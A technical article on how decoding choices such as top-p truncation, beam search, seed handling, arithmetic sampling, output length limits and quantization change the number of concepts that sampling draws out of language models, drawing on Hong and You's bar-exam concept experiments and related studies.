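Truncation can leave the protocol able to produce only a small share of the names on a list of concepts, even when each cut looks mild. Top-p 0.95 keeps at least 95% of the probability at each step, but over 16 steps this guarantees only 0.95^16, or 44%, of the probability of whole outputs. The probability kept is usually higher, because the set of allowed tokens often contains more than the required 95%.

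Truncation also changes how often the surviving texts appear. At each step, the program divides the probability of each token it kept by the total probability of those tokens, which *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) calls the local normalisation constant. A text becomes about 1.5 times as frequent if it passes through four steps that each keep 90% of the probability, but its frequency doesn't change if those steps cut nothing. So generation frequencies measured with top-p differ from the model's own probabilities even for concepts that truncation doesn't remove.

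### How many concepts top-p removed

Hong and You measured the loss of concepts on Qwen2.5-7B, using their request for US bar exam concepts. They ran each setting eight times at temperature 1, with 2,048 outputs per run. The table gives the average number of distinct concepts per run and the overlap between runs (Jaccard similarity).

| Length limit | Setting | Concepts per run | Overlap between runs |
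|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | Ancestral | 154.8 | 0.271 |
| 16 tokens | Top-p 0.95 | 97.6 | 0.391 |
| 16 tokens | Top-p 0.90 | 65.9 | 0.448 |
| 32 tokens | Ancestral | 365.9 | 0.275 |
| 32 tokens | Top-p 0.95 | 251.9 | 0.383 |
| 32 tokens | Top-p 0.90 | 196.0 | 0.440 |

With the 16-token limit, top-p 0.95 removed 37% of the concepts and top-p 0.90 removed 57%. With the longer limit, they removed 31% and 46%. About 98% of lines yielded a usable concept under every setting, so badly formatted output doesn't explain these differences.

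Truncated lists overlap more, which could make them look more trustworthy, but they can be less complete. Truncation raised the similarity by removing concepts that appeared in only some runs, and it also reduced the number of concepts that two runs share. Two typical ancestral runs with the 16-token limit share about 66 concepts, compared with 55 at top-p 0.95 and 41 at top-p 0.90.

These counts don't show how many of the lost concepts were real. Hong and You searched court records for concepts from 21 models, and their results suggest that rare concepts are somewhat less reliable. In 19 of the models, concepts that appeared more often were more likely to be in the records, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Rarity is therefore a poor test of whether a concept is real. An investigator who is worried about false concepts would do better to sample without truncation and check the results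 afterwards, because truncation can remove real concepts before anyone can check them.

These results all come from short lists of terms produced by an assistant-trained model that had been told the domain. Kwon and Zou's topic survey used top-p 0.9 with almost no prompt, so it probably missed some things too. But broad categories should be much less likely to be missed than individual terms, because a category such as archaeology can appear in thousands of different texts.

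### Why developers truncate

Truncation is common even though it removes rare concepts, mainly because long texts sampled from the full distribution tend to become incoherent. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling to address this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method.

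"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" compared generated passages with human text by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Human text scored 12.4 and ancestral samples scored 22.7, so the samples were much less predictable. They were also often incoherent, and one about stranded whales mentioned a species called the "umidauda". Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 scored 13.1, close to human text, while top-k sampling with k = 40 scored 6.9, which is too predictable.

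Holtzman and colleagues blame the problems of ancestral sampling on the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together come up fairly often. When an odd token is sampled, it becomes part of the context and makes the following predictions worse. Ancestral sampling still came closest of all the methods to the vocabulary of human text, although it used rare words slightly too often.

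Without truncation, longer outputs are much more likely to be spoiled by a bad token. If tokens that would spoil the text have 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has only a 13% chance of avoiding them all, compared with 85% for a 16-token output. The case for truncation is therefore strong for essays but much weaker for short lists of concepts, where a bad token spoils only one small output that a later check can discard.

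Hewitt and colleagues offer an explanation for the bad tail. They treat the model's next-word distribution as a mixture,

P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

where Q is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. Training encourages such a mixture because the penalty for a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that ruled out a word and then met it in the data would pay an enormous penalty, so it is safer to leave a little probability on everything. On this view, truncation tries to undo the mixing and recover the words that could really occur.

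They illustrated the problem with a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from a text collection. Its samples were locally coherent, but adding the same small probability to every word let the model draw words that had never followed the previous four. It then had no counts for the new context, and the text turned to gibberish.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a probability threshold can remove every impossible token, given one assumption. Suppose the model always gives a token at least a fraction e^(−δ) of its true probability. The tokens that can really occur then receive at least e^(−δ) of the model's total probability, which leaves at most

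τ = 1 − e^(−δ)

for any token that can't occur. If the program keeps only tokens with a probability above τ, everything it samples is possible.

Even if the model never understated a token's probability by more than 5%, this guarantee would require a threshold of 0.05, which is high enough to delete concept E in the earlier example. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds necessarily discard some real tokens.

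One source of error in a model's probabilities is the softmax bottleneck. The model calculates scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution and has to get some probabilities wrong. An alternative to ordinary threshold truncation uses the structure of that calculation to identify unlikely tokens that must be possible, so it can keep a good token while rejecting a more likely bad one. In pilot tests it beat ordinary thresholds at settings close to greedy decoding, but an investigator looking for rare concepts would use very different settings.

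### Models already underestimate rare text

The tail also contains real text, and there is evidence that models give it too little probability even before truncation. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) compared a model's probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, for which they could calculate the true probability of every sentence.

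They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models consistently gave the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the error levelled off before reaching zero.

To find out where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences with up to 30 random changes, such as swapping or deleting tokens. The models gave the heavily damaged sentences too much probability. This supports the idea that part of the tail is error, but it also means that rare, well-formed sentences get too little probability even before truncation. Truncation then removes some of them along with the damaged ones, since it relies only on the model's probabilities.

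But after about five passes through the training data, a model's probability estimates for sentences in that data were almost exactly right, however rare the sentences were. So the underestimation may not apply to text that a model has been trained on many times, which matters if the aim is to recover its training data.

It's hard to say how large the effect is in current models, because LeBrun and colleagues tested small models on an artificial language that is probably less structured than English. They expected their setup to make the task easier, since the models they tested were of the same kind as the one that generated the language.

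### Newer truncation rules

Several newer rules are designed to cut the low-probability tail without deleting reasonable words. Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta sampling, which deletes a word only if its probability is both below a small fixed limit and low for that distribution. Min-p deletes words whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely word's. Depending on the setting, either rule can keep a word that has a 4% probability after "Donald".

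*XTC* (2026) compares these rules on 24 creative-writing prompts, using a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. One of its measures, Distinct-2, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. Top-p 0.95 scored 0.542, eta sampling 0.581 and min-p 0.598. Combining min-p with XTC, a rule that sometimes removes the most likely tokens instead of the least likely, raised the score to 0.695.

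The test is small and measures variety of wording, so it doesn't show that any of these rules would reveal more concepts. XTC might well reveal concepts that more likely choices usually crowd out. But it makes the most common choices rarer, so an investigator couldn't use its samples to estimate how often the model would normally mention something.

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to choosing a truncation method. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* cites an evaluation in which top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another at temperature 1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These problems test whether the model can reach one right answer, so removing alternatives does little harm. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, the exclusion rate, which is how often truncation rules out the words people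 actually choose.

### Why greedy and beam search don't work

Greedy decoding is the extreme case of truncation because it keeps only the most likely token at each step. It produces the same text every time from a given opening, unless small numerical differences between computers change the result, so running it repeatedly from that opening adds nothing.

Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. The number it keeps is the beam width. Beam search comes closer to finding the most probable whole text, but that is the wrong goal for open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search with GPT-2 often repeated the same phrases, and that with a beam width of 64 or more, the model tended to stop immediately after the opening.

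The search method did not cause the model to stop immediately. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most likely output. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation already less likely than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

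For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most likely translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sequence token. This happened more often with longer sentences, and with almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. Exact search, which always finds the most likely output, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3, but only because it usually failed to find the most likely output.

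Part of this came from how developers trained the models. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that the share of empty translations falls sharply, in one case almost to zero, after changes such as adding artificial training examples or dropping label smoothing. Label smoothing moves a little probability to wrong tokens during training.

Empty outputs are also common in larger, general-purpose models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find the most likely output of LLaMA-7B, a Meta base model, for each of 1,000 instructions. That output was empty for 70.7% of them. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model that other developers had trained further to follow instructions. When LLaMA's most likely output wasn't empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with one right answer.

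Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would give the empty text a higher probability than any other single text. An open question has many good answers, which divide the probability among them, but there is only one empty text. Suppose a model stops immediately one time in 1,000 and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely good texts. Each good text then has a probability of about one in a million, so the empty text is about a thousand times more likely than any of them, although 99.9% of samples are good.

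In one published example, a scientific paper has 2^100 equally likely good abstracts, and a few training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. The most likely single output is then a bad one, unless fewer than about 8 in 10^30 training examples are bad.

An empty prompt is about as open as a task can be, so the most likely unprompted output may well be empty text. Excluding empty text wouldn't solve the investigator's problem. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most likely output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, and their translation and story models usually produced fluent text once the length allowed a full sentence. But each search returned only one text per prompt and length, which doesn't show what else the model might have written.

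## Random seeds, fixed sampling schedules and repeatability

Searching for the most likely output gives one text, often an empty one, so an investigator who wants many different texts has to draw tokens at random. Reproducing the outputs then requires the same random numbers, and different numbers would have given a somewhat different list of concepts.

### What a random seed fixes

The same random seed always gives the same random numbers, but software can use them to choose tokens in different ways. The simplest way is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains the next random number. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a different method, used by vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models. For every token v in the vocabulary, vLLM draws a random number q_v from an exponential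 distribution with mean 1. It outputs the token with the largest value of p_v / q_v, where p_v is the token's probability. This method also chooses each token with probability exactly p_v.

A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling but not the model's probabilities, so a tiny change in one probability can lead to a completely different text even with the same seed. Suppose the boundary between two tokens lies at 0.5000 and the random number is 0.49995. If the boundary moves to 0.4999, the program picks the other token, which then becomes context for everything after it.

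### Why the same seed can give different text

Such tiny changes are common, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains their source. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. When the company's researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

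When repeated runs give different results, the main cause in practice is batching. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Multiplying one row of numbers on its own gave a different result from multiplying the same row together with 2,047 others. Another common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a processor and got bit-for-bit identical results.

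The same request may get different answers even at temperature 0, depending on how busy the provider's server is, which users can't control. This may be one reason identical reruns of the Babylon crawls agreed so poorly at that setting. A change of hardware or software version can also alter the results.

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. SGLang, another program for running models, now has a deterministic mode built on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

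When Liu and Han reran the same prompts with the same seeds in vLLM without such a remedy, only 13% of one small model's outputs and 7% of another's were identical. The outputs were up to 128 tokens long. If all of them were that long and a change was equally likely at every token, between 70% and 80% of 16-token outputs would stay the same.

The overall statistics were much more stable than the individual texts. Liu and Han also repeated three experiments in which they retrained a model on its own output for three rounds. The variety of wording, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.017 between repetitions.

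Hong and You claim exact repeatability only on a single processor type and software setup. Anyone who wants others to be able to check a list of concepts should therefore publish the outputs as well as the seed.

### How one number selects a whole text

Hong and You replace random draws with a fixed schedule that relies on arithmetic sampling, which Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Arithmetic Sampling* and adapted from arithmetic coding, a data compression method. Arithmetic sampling uses a single number between 0 and 1, called a code, for the whole text, whereas ordinary sampling needs new random numbers for every token.

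For example, if a model had only three tokens, "law", "tort" and an end-of-sequence token, the program would first divide the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities of the first token. It would keep the segment that contains the code, divide that segment in proportion to the probabilities of the second token, and so on. The table shows the steps for the code 0.625, with each token's probability and segment.

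| Step | "law" | "tort" | End | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4: 0 to 0.4 | 0.4: 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2: 0.8 to 1 | "tort" |
| 2 | 0.6: 0.4 to 0.64 | 0.1: 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.3: 0.68 to 0.8 | "law" |
| 3 | 0.1: 0.4 to 0.424 | 0.1: 0.424 to 0.448 | 0.8: 0.448 to 0.64 | End |

The code 0.625 therefore gives the text "tort law", as does any other code from 0.448 up to 0.64. In general, if the current segment runs from L to U, and the tokens listed before the chosen one have a total probability of F, the new segment runs from

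L + (U − L) × F to L + (U − L) × (F + p)

where p is the chosen token's probability. The final segment is as long as the probability of the whole text, which here is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. A code drawn at random therefore lands in it 19.2% of the time, so arithmetic sampling with random codes is just another way to do ancestral sampling. It also takes no more computation.

Texts that begin with the same tokens occupy neighbouring parts of the line, so codes that are far apart tend to give texts with different openings. Those texts may still have similar meanings, because the order of tokens in the vocabulary has little to do with what the tokens mean.

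### Spacing the codes evenly

Independent random codes cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. Vilnis and colleagues replaced them with N evenly spaced codes, 1/(N+1), 2/(N+1) and so on, and shifted all of them by the same random amount. Any code that passes 1 wraps around and continues from 0.

The random shift prevents bias. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, a single code fixed at 0.5 will always select the first. With a random shift, each token appears with the right probability on average. In machine translation, this method more than halved the standard deviation of estimates of the average translation score. Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) found in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* that it gave more varied outputs than ancestral sampling and raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by three to five percentage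 points.

An even grid has the drawback that every code moves if the investigator later decides to take more samples. Hong and You avoid this with the Van der Corput sequence, which begins

1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, …

The nth number is n written in binary, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, which is the same reversed, and 0.101 in binary is 5/8, or 0.625, the code in the example above. New numbers fill the gaps between the earlier ones, so an investigator can extend a run without changing the codes already in use.

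Mathematicians measure how evenly N codes fill the line by their discrepancy:

D_N = the largest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of |share of codes below x − x|

For N codes, the discrepancy of the Van der Corput sequence shrinks at least as fast as a constant times log N / N, while that of random codes shrinks only like N^(−1/2). With 8,192 codes, these rates give about 0.001 and 0.011, ignoring the constants.

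### Why even spacing does little for rare texts

Spacing the codes evenly makes the counts of common openings very accurate. If 10% of a model's texts begin with the same word, about 205 of 2,048 outputs should begin with it. The count will be within two of 205 with an even grid, but will often be off by 14 or more with random codes.

The advantage disappears for texts with a probability well below 1/N. Their segments are shorter than the gaps between the codes, so whether a code lands in one depends on the random shift. The table compares the chance of finding a particular text at least once for different average numbers of expected appearances.

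| Expected appearances in the run | Random codes | Even grid with a random shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | about 100% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

For a run of 2,048 outputs, even spacing makes the most difference for texts that appear about once in 2,048 outputs, and almost no difference for a text that appears once in 20,000.

These figures also apply almost exactly to Hong and You's schedule, because the first 2,047 Van der Corput numbers are the points of an even grid with a spacing of 1/2,048, in a different order.

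Even spacing probably helps less with concept lists than the table suggests. "Res judicata" might be the first term in one output and the third in another, after many different pairs of terms. Each of these texts has its own short segment somewhere on the line, so spacing the codes evenly does little to control how often the concept appears in total.

### Evenly spaced and random codes compared

To test the schedule, Hong and You compared three sources of randomness on Qwen2.5-7B, again with eight runs of 2,048 outputs each. They gave each Van der Corput run a different shift.

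| Length limit | Source of randomness | Concepts per run | Overlap between runs (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | Van der Corput codes | 164.4 | 0.316 |
| 16 tokens | Random codes | 161.6 | 0.279 |
| 16 tokens | Ancestral sampling | 154.8 | 0.271 |
| 32 tokens | Van der Corput codes | 356.6 | 0.293 |
| 32 tokens | Random codes | 358.2 | 0.281 |
| 32 tokens | Ancestral sampling | 365.9 | 0.275 |

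All three produced about the same number of concepts. Van der Corput codes produced the most with the shorter limit and the fewest with the longer one, but the differences were no larger than the usual variation between runs. Hong and You therefore present the schedule as a more repeatable way to sample and don't claim that it finds more concepts.

With 16 tokens, the Van der Corput schedule made the runs more alike. Two typical runs share about 79 concepts, compared with 71 for random codes and 66 for ancestral sampling. Random codes and ancestral sampling draw from the same distribution, so the difference between them is due to chance and roughly shows the size of the noise.

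A second test with eight shifts, apparently with the same settings, gives another estimate of the noise: the average overlap for Van der Corput codes was 0.339 instead of 0.316. The improvement over random codes is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The gap between Van der Corput and random codes shrank from 0.037 to 0.012 with 32-token outputs. A possible explanation is that the schedule mainly controls how outputs begin, and longer outputs have more concepts further from the start, but Hong and You did not test this.

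A better sampling schedule can't bring out many more concepts, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets more variety by having a model list several options, then using an outside random number generator to pick one with equal chances for each. But, as with XTC, the results no longer follow the model's probabilities.

### What a single run misses

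A list that a fixed schedule reproduces exactly may still be incomplete, since a different shift gives a different list. Hong and You tested this by running each model with eight shifts and counting the concepts that appeared in every run, which they call core concepts. The results here are for the original, uncompressed models.

| Model | Length limit | Concepts per run | Core concepts | Core share | Overlap (Jaccard) |
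|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 tokens | 163 | 42 | 7.6% | 0.339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 tokens | 355 | 84 | 6.6% | 0.306 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 tokens | 1,838 | 268 | 3.0% | 0.185 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 tokens | 3,822 | 416 | 2.1% | 0.158 |

The core shares are consistent with a total that counts every concept found in any of the eight runs. With the 16-token limit, that total would be about 550 concepts for Qwen and 9,000 for Llama, so a single run found less than a third of Qwen's total and about a fifth of Llama's. The combined lists are probably incomplete too, because a ninth run would almost certainly add more concepts.

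Core concepts are the ones that appear often enough to turn up in every run of a given size, and they aren't necessarily the ones a model knows best. In eight independent runs of 2,048 outputs each, a concept that appears on average once in 500 outputs has an 87% chance of being in all eight. The chance falls to 33% for a concept that appears once in 1,000 outputs, and to practically zero for one that appears once in 10,000, although the rarest concept still has an 81% chance of appearing in at least one run. With four times as many outputs per run, the concept that appears once in 1,000 would almost always be in the core.

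Variation between runs matters most when an investigator compares two models. The overlaps in the table imply that, with the 16-token limit, only about half of the concepts in one Qwen run appear in the next, and less than a third do for Llama. If someone ran two identical copies of Llama once each, with different random numbers, more than two thirds of each list would be missing from the other. They could easily mistake this for a difference in what the models know.

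Hong and You's results for compressed models show how to use run-to-run overlap as a baseline. The original Llama and a version compressed to 8 bits with GPTQ had an overlap of 0.170, just below the 0.185 between runs of the original model. The comparison is rough because the runs in the compression test were larger, but it gives little reason to think that this compression changed which concepts the model produces. The 4-bit GPTQ version, however, shared only 4 concepts with the original, out of 1,502 and 5,259, which is too small an overlap to be explained by chance.

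### When many outputs share a seed

A fixed seed can also make outputs within a run too similar. vLLM lets users apply one set of sampling options to a batch of prompts. Liu and Han found that if those options include a seed, every request uses the same random numbers at each step. With an empty prompt, the probabilities are also the same, so every request produces the same text.

In a 2025 study, Kazdan and colleagues sampled Google's Gemma-2-27B and other models and retrained them on the results. Their code sends 64 empty prompts at a time, with one seed, and asks for 64 outputs from each. When Liu and Han ran the same request with a small Qwen model, the 4,096 outputs contained only 64 different texts, each appearing 64 times. A newer version of vLLM gave 166 different texts, because small numerical differences made some of the copies diverge.

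In one published Gemma dataset of 12,531 texts, only 907 were distinct, and about three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred between 54 and 60 times. Liu and Han caution that they can't tell how many of the copies the model would have written regardless of the seed, and they did not re-examine the study's conclusions.

This mistake would be serious for anyone counting concepts. The investigator would think they had 4,096 outputs when they had only 64 distinct ones, and a term from a single text would appear 64 times.

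Prompts that differ from one another don't produce whole copies, but they still produce shared phrases. In vLLM's method, a token with an unusually small random draw has an advantage, and with a shared seed it has that advantage in every output at the same step. If the token has probability p and its draw is x, it wins with probability

w = e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

A token with a probability of 5% is chosen 38% of the time when its random draw is 0.051, which is among the smallest 5% of draws. In one test, StableLM-2-1.6B wrote the token for "in" at the same position in 262 of 800 texts, when about five would have been normal. Two other models whose tokenizers give "in" the same token ID wrote it at that position in 281 and 268 texts.

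Each output is still a fair sample on its own, so the problem can be detected only by comparing outputs. For five of the models, between 6% and 9% of texts began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% when every request had its own seed.

Hugging Face's standard generation function keeps the outputs in a batch independent, but SGLang's deterministic mode gives all the parallel outputs of one request the same seed. As of September 2026, a proposed fix was still awaiting approval. A setting meant to make results repeatable can therefore also make them less varied.

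### Replaying the same seed through retraining

Training a model on its own outputs can make the shared phrases grow. Liu and Han tested this with eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of 8 to 16 words from Wikipedia articles. Liu and Han then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the resulting texts, and that copy wrote the texts for the next round.

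Their measure of variety works like Distinct-2, but with four-word sequences, so a value of 1 means no sequence repeats. It started between 0.98 and 1 in the two models they tested with all four ways of choosing seeds. The table shows the values after three rounds of retraining.

| Same seed for every request in a round | Same seeds in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
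| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Variety collapsed only when the requests shared a seed and every round reused it. Training makes the tokens sampled in one round more likely, and reusing the same random numbers then tends to select those tokens again in the next. The phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts from the original StableLM-2-1.6B. It appeared in 16 after one round of retraining, 577 after two and all 800 after three.

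The model also learned the phrase. When Liu and Han gave every request its own seed after the third round, 46% of the texts still contained it. An investigator who sampled this model without knowing its history might conclude that the phrase was common in the original training data, even though it came from a particular set of random numbers.

A new shared seed in each round slowed this process but didn't always stop it. In StableLM-3B, the phrase "British Army Chief General" first became common after four rounds, when it appeared in 3.4% of texts, and it reached 14.5% after eight. In Minitron-4B, one phrase jumped to 30% after eight rounds. Removing the cause requires a separate seed for every request.

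Liu and Han ran most of these experiments only once, on small models and with one training recipe. At temperature 0.7, reusing a shared seed made no clear difference over six rounds in the two StableLM models. They didn't repeat the retraining with empty prompts, where a shared seed produces whole copies instead of shared phrases, so the effect could differ there.

### Choosing seeds and reporting overlap

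Every output should have its own seed, and the seeds should follow a simple rule so that others can reconstruct them. For runs of fewer than 100,000 outputs, the seed could be 100,000 times the run number plus the output number. Leaving out the seed also keeps the outputs in a vLLM batch independent, but makes the run harder to repeat.

Before counting concepts, the investigator should check how many outputs are exact copies and how many begin with the same three words. Some repetition is normal when every output continues the same opening text, so the investigator needs a comparison batch with separate seeds to know how much to expect.

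Several runs are much more informative than one, and they don't have to require more outputs. A researcher can divide 16,384 independent outputs into eight runs of 2,048. The combined list is the same as for one large run, but comparing the runs also shows how much the list depends on chance. A report should give the number of outputs per run, the average number of concepts per run, the combined total, the average overlap between runs and the size of the core.

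Top-p raises the overlap between runs by removing rare concepts, so a high overlap isn't a goal in itself. Evenly spaced codes are a reasonable way to make short lists more repeatable, but the outputs aren't independent, so statistical formulas that assume independence may give wrong answers. Comparing models requires several runs of each, and the overlap between models is evidence that they differ only if it is clearly lower than the overlap between runs of each model.

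## How output length and stopping change the count

The number of concepts found depends on how long each output is. The table shows how many distinct law concepts Hong and You found in 8,192 outputs at each of their two length limits.

| Model | Version | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 384 | 809 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ, 4 bits | 1,052 | 1,899 | 1.8 times |
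| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 55 | 101 | 1.8 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 5,259 | 10,922 | 2.1 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4 bits | 6,878 | 14,654 | 2.1 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 1,502 | 5,360 | 3.6 times |

Longer outputs give a model more room to name concepts, but the extra room can't fully explain their effect on the count. Doubling the number of outputs from 4,096 to 8,192 at the 16-token limit also doubles the room, yet it raised the count by a factor of only 1.6 for the original Qwen and 1.7 for the original Llama, because many of the additional terms were repeats. A higher limit also cuts off fewer names and lets more terms follow other terms in the same output.

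### Names that don't fit

A term counts only if the model finishes it within the output limit. If a term takes k tokens, including the line break after it, and the limit is L tokens, it must start at one of the first L − k + 1 positions.

| Length of name | Starting positions that work, 16-token limit | 32-token limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 14 | 30 | 2.1 times |
| 6 tokens | 11 | 27 | 2.5 times |
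| 10 tokens | 7 | 23 | 3.3 times |

If all starting positions are equally likely, a 16-token limit cuts off a three-token name about 12% of the time and a ten-token name 56% of the time. "Tort" is therefore much less likely to be cut off than "Hague Convention on child abduction", which appeared only once among the 8,192 outputs of another model, Gemma-2-9B. That low count doesn't necessarily mean the model rarely starts to write the name.

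Discarding the unfinished line is still better than keeping it, because a fragment such as "negligent infliction of" would be wrongly counted as a concept. An investigator can avoid unfinished lines by limiting the number of lines instead of tokens, or by letting the model finish the line it is on.

Read literally, the rule in Hong and You's appendix discards any last line without a line break after it, even if the model finished the term and then stopped, so it would remove good concepts. Their line counts suggest this didn't happen in practice, because the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen wrote only about 2.3 tokens per output but still averaged slightly more than one usable line.

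### Terms that follow other terms

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) distinguishes sampling answers independently from having a model list several answers in one pass. An output with three terms is a short list made in one pass, so only the first term depends on the prompt alone. A model tends not to repeat a term already on the list, which leaves more probability for new ones. But after "offer" and "acceptance", it will probably continue with contract law, so the list may stay within one small area.

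In these tests, the later terms seem to have added variety overall. With the 32-token limit, 2,048 outputs from the original Llama contained 3,822 concepts on average. With the 16-token limit, 4,096 outputs contained 3,084, although the maximum total number of tokens was the same. Some of the difference must come from names that the shorter limit cut off, and the published counts can't separate this effect from the added variety.

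Terms from the same output aren't independent evidence. If 1,000 outputs have five terms each, they contain 5,000 terms but only 1,000 independent samples, so formulas for statistical error should use the number of outputs as the sample size.

### The compressed model that kept writing

Hong and You found that compressing Qwen with AWQ made it surface 2.7 times as many concepts. The original model stores each weight in 16 bits, while a 4-bit version has only 16 levels to represent each weight. AWQ limits the resulting error by protecting the roughly 1% of weights that handle the strongest signals inside the model.

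Both versions wrote 8,192 outputs with a limit of 16 tokens, so the comparison looks fair. But the outputs weren't equally long. The paper doesn't give their average length, but it does give the number of concepts per 10,000 tokens, which was 73.05 for the original and 80.94 for AWQ. Simple arithmetic gives the rest:

Original: 384 / 73.05 × 10,000 ≈ 52,600 tokens, or 6.4 per output

AWQ: 1,052 / 80.94 × 10,000 ≈ 130,000 tokens, or 15.9 per output

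The AWQ version wrote about two and a half times as much text because it nearly always continued to the limit, while the original usually stopped much earlier.

Judging by its average output lengths, the original Qwen usually wrote one short term and stopped. In the smaller runs of 2,048 outputs, raising the limit from 16 to 32 tokens increased its average length from 6.4 to 10.9 tokens. A higher limit lengthens only the outputs that had reached the lower one, and by at most 16 tokens each, so at least 28% of outputs must have reached 16 tokens. No more than 36% can have done so, because the average under the lower limit was only 6.4. The remaining outputs, about two thirds, averaged fewer than three tokens.

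The request's wording, "Please output ONE concept per line", may have encouraged this, since a model could easily interpret it as a request for one concept. After the first term, the original usually generated the end-of-sequence token, while the AWQ version usually generated a line break. A change in probability at that one point could account for much of the difference in the counts.

### How large is the advantage?

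The table compares AWQ with the original in five ways. The first three rows follow directly from Hong and You's figures, and the last two are estimates that don't appear in their paper.

| Basis of comparison | Qwen: AWQ / original | Llama: AWQ / original |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of outputs | 2.74 | 1.31 |
| Concepts per token | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Concepts per line | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Same number of tokens | about 1.5 | about 1.3 |
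| Same number of lines | about 1.6 | about 1.3 |

For the fourth row, the AWQ version of Qwen would need about 3,300 outputs to match the original's total of 52,600 tokens. Hong and You report 427 concepts for its first 2,048 outputs and 669 for its first 4,096. A straight line between those points gives about 577 concepts at 3,300 outputs, 1.5 times the original's 384.

Dividing the number of concepts by the number of tokens gives an unfair comparison between samples of different sizes. New text contains more and more repeats as a sample grows, so the number of concepts per token falls and the model that wrote more scores lower. With the same request and the same limit, the original Qwen had 126 concepts per 10,000 tokens in runs of 2,048 outputs but only 73 in the run of 8,192, a drop of 42%.

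Another 4-bit version of Qwen, made with BNB, shows how misleading the measure can be. It surfaced 335 concepts, fewer than the original, but scored 80.24 per 10,000 tokens, almost the same as AWQ. It stopped after about 5.1 tokens on average, even sooner than the original. With the same number of tokens, the original would have surfaced about 326, so this compression made hardly any difference to the number of concepts.

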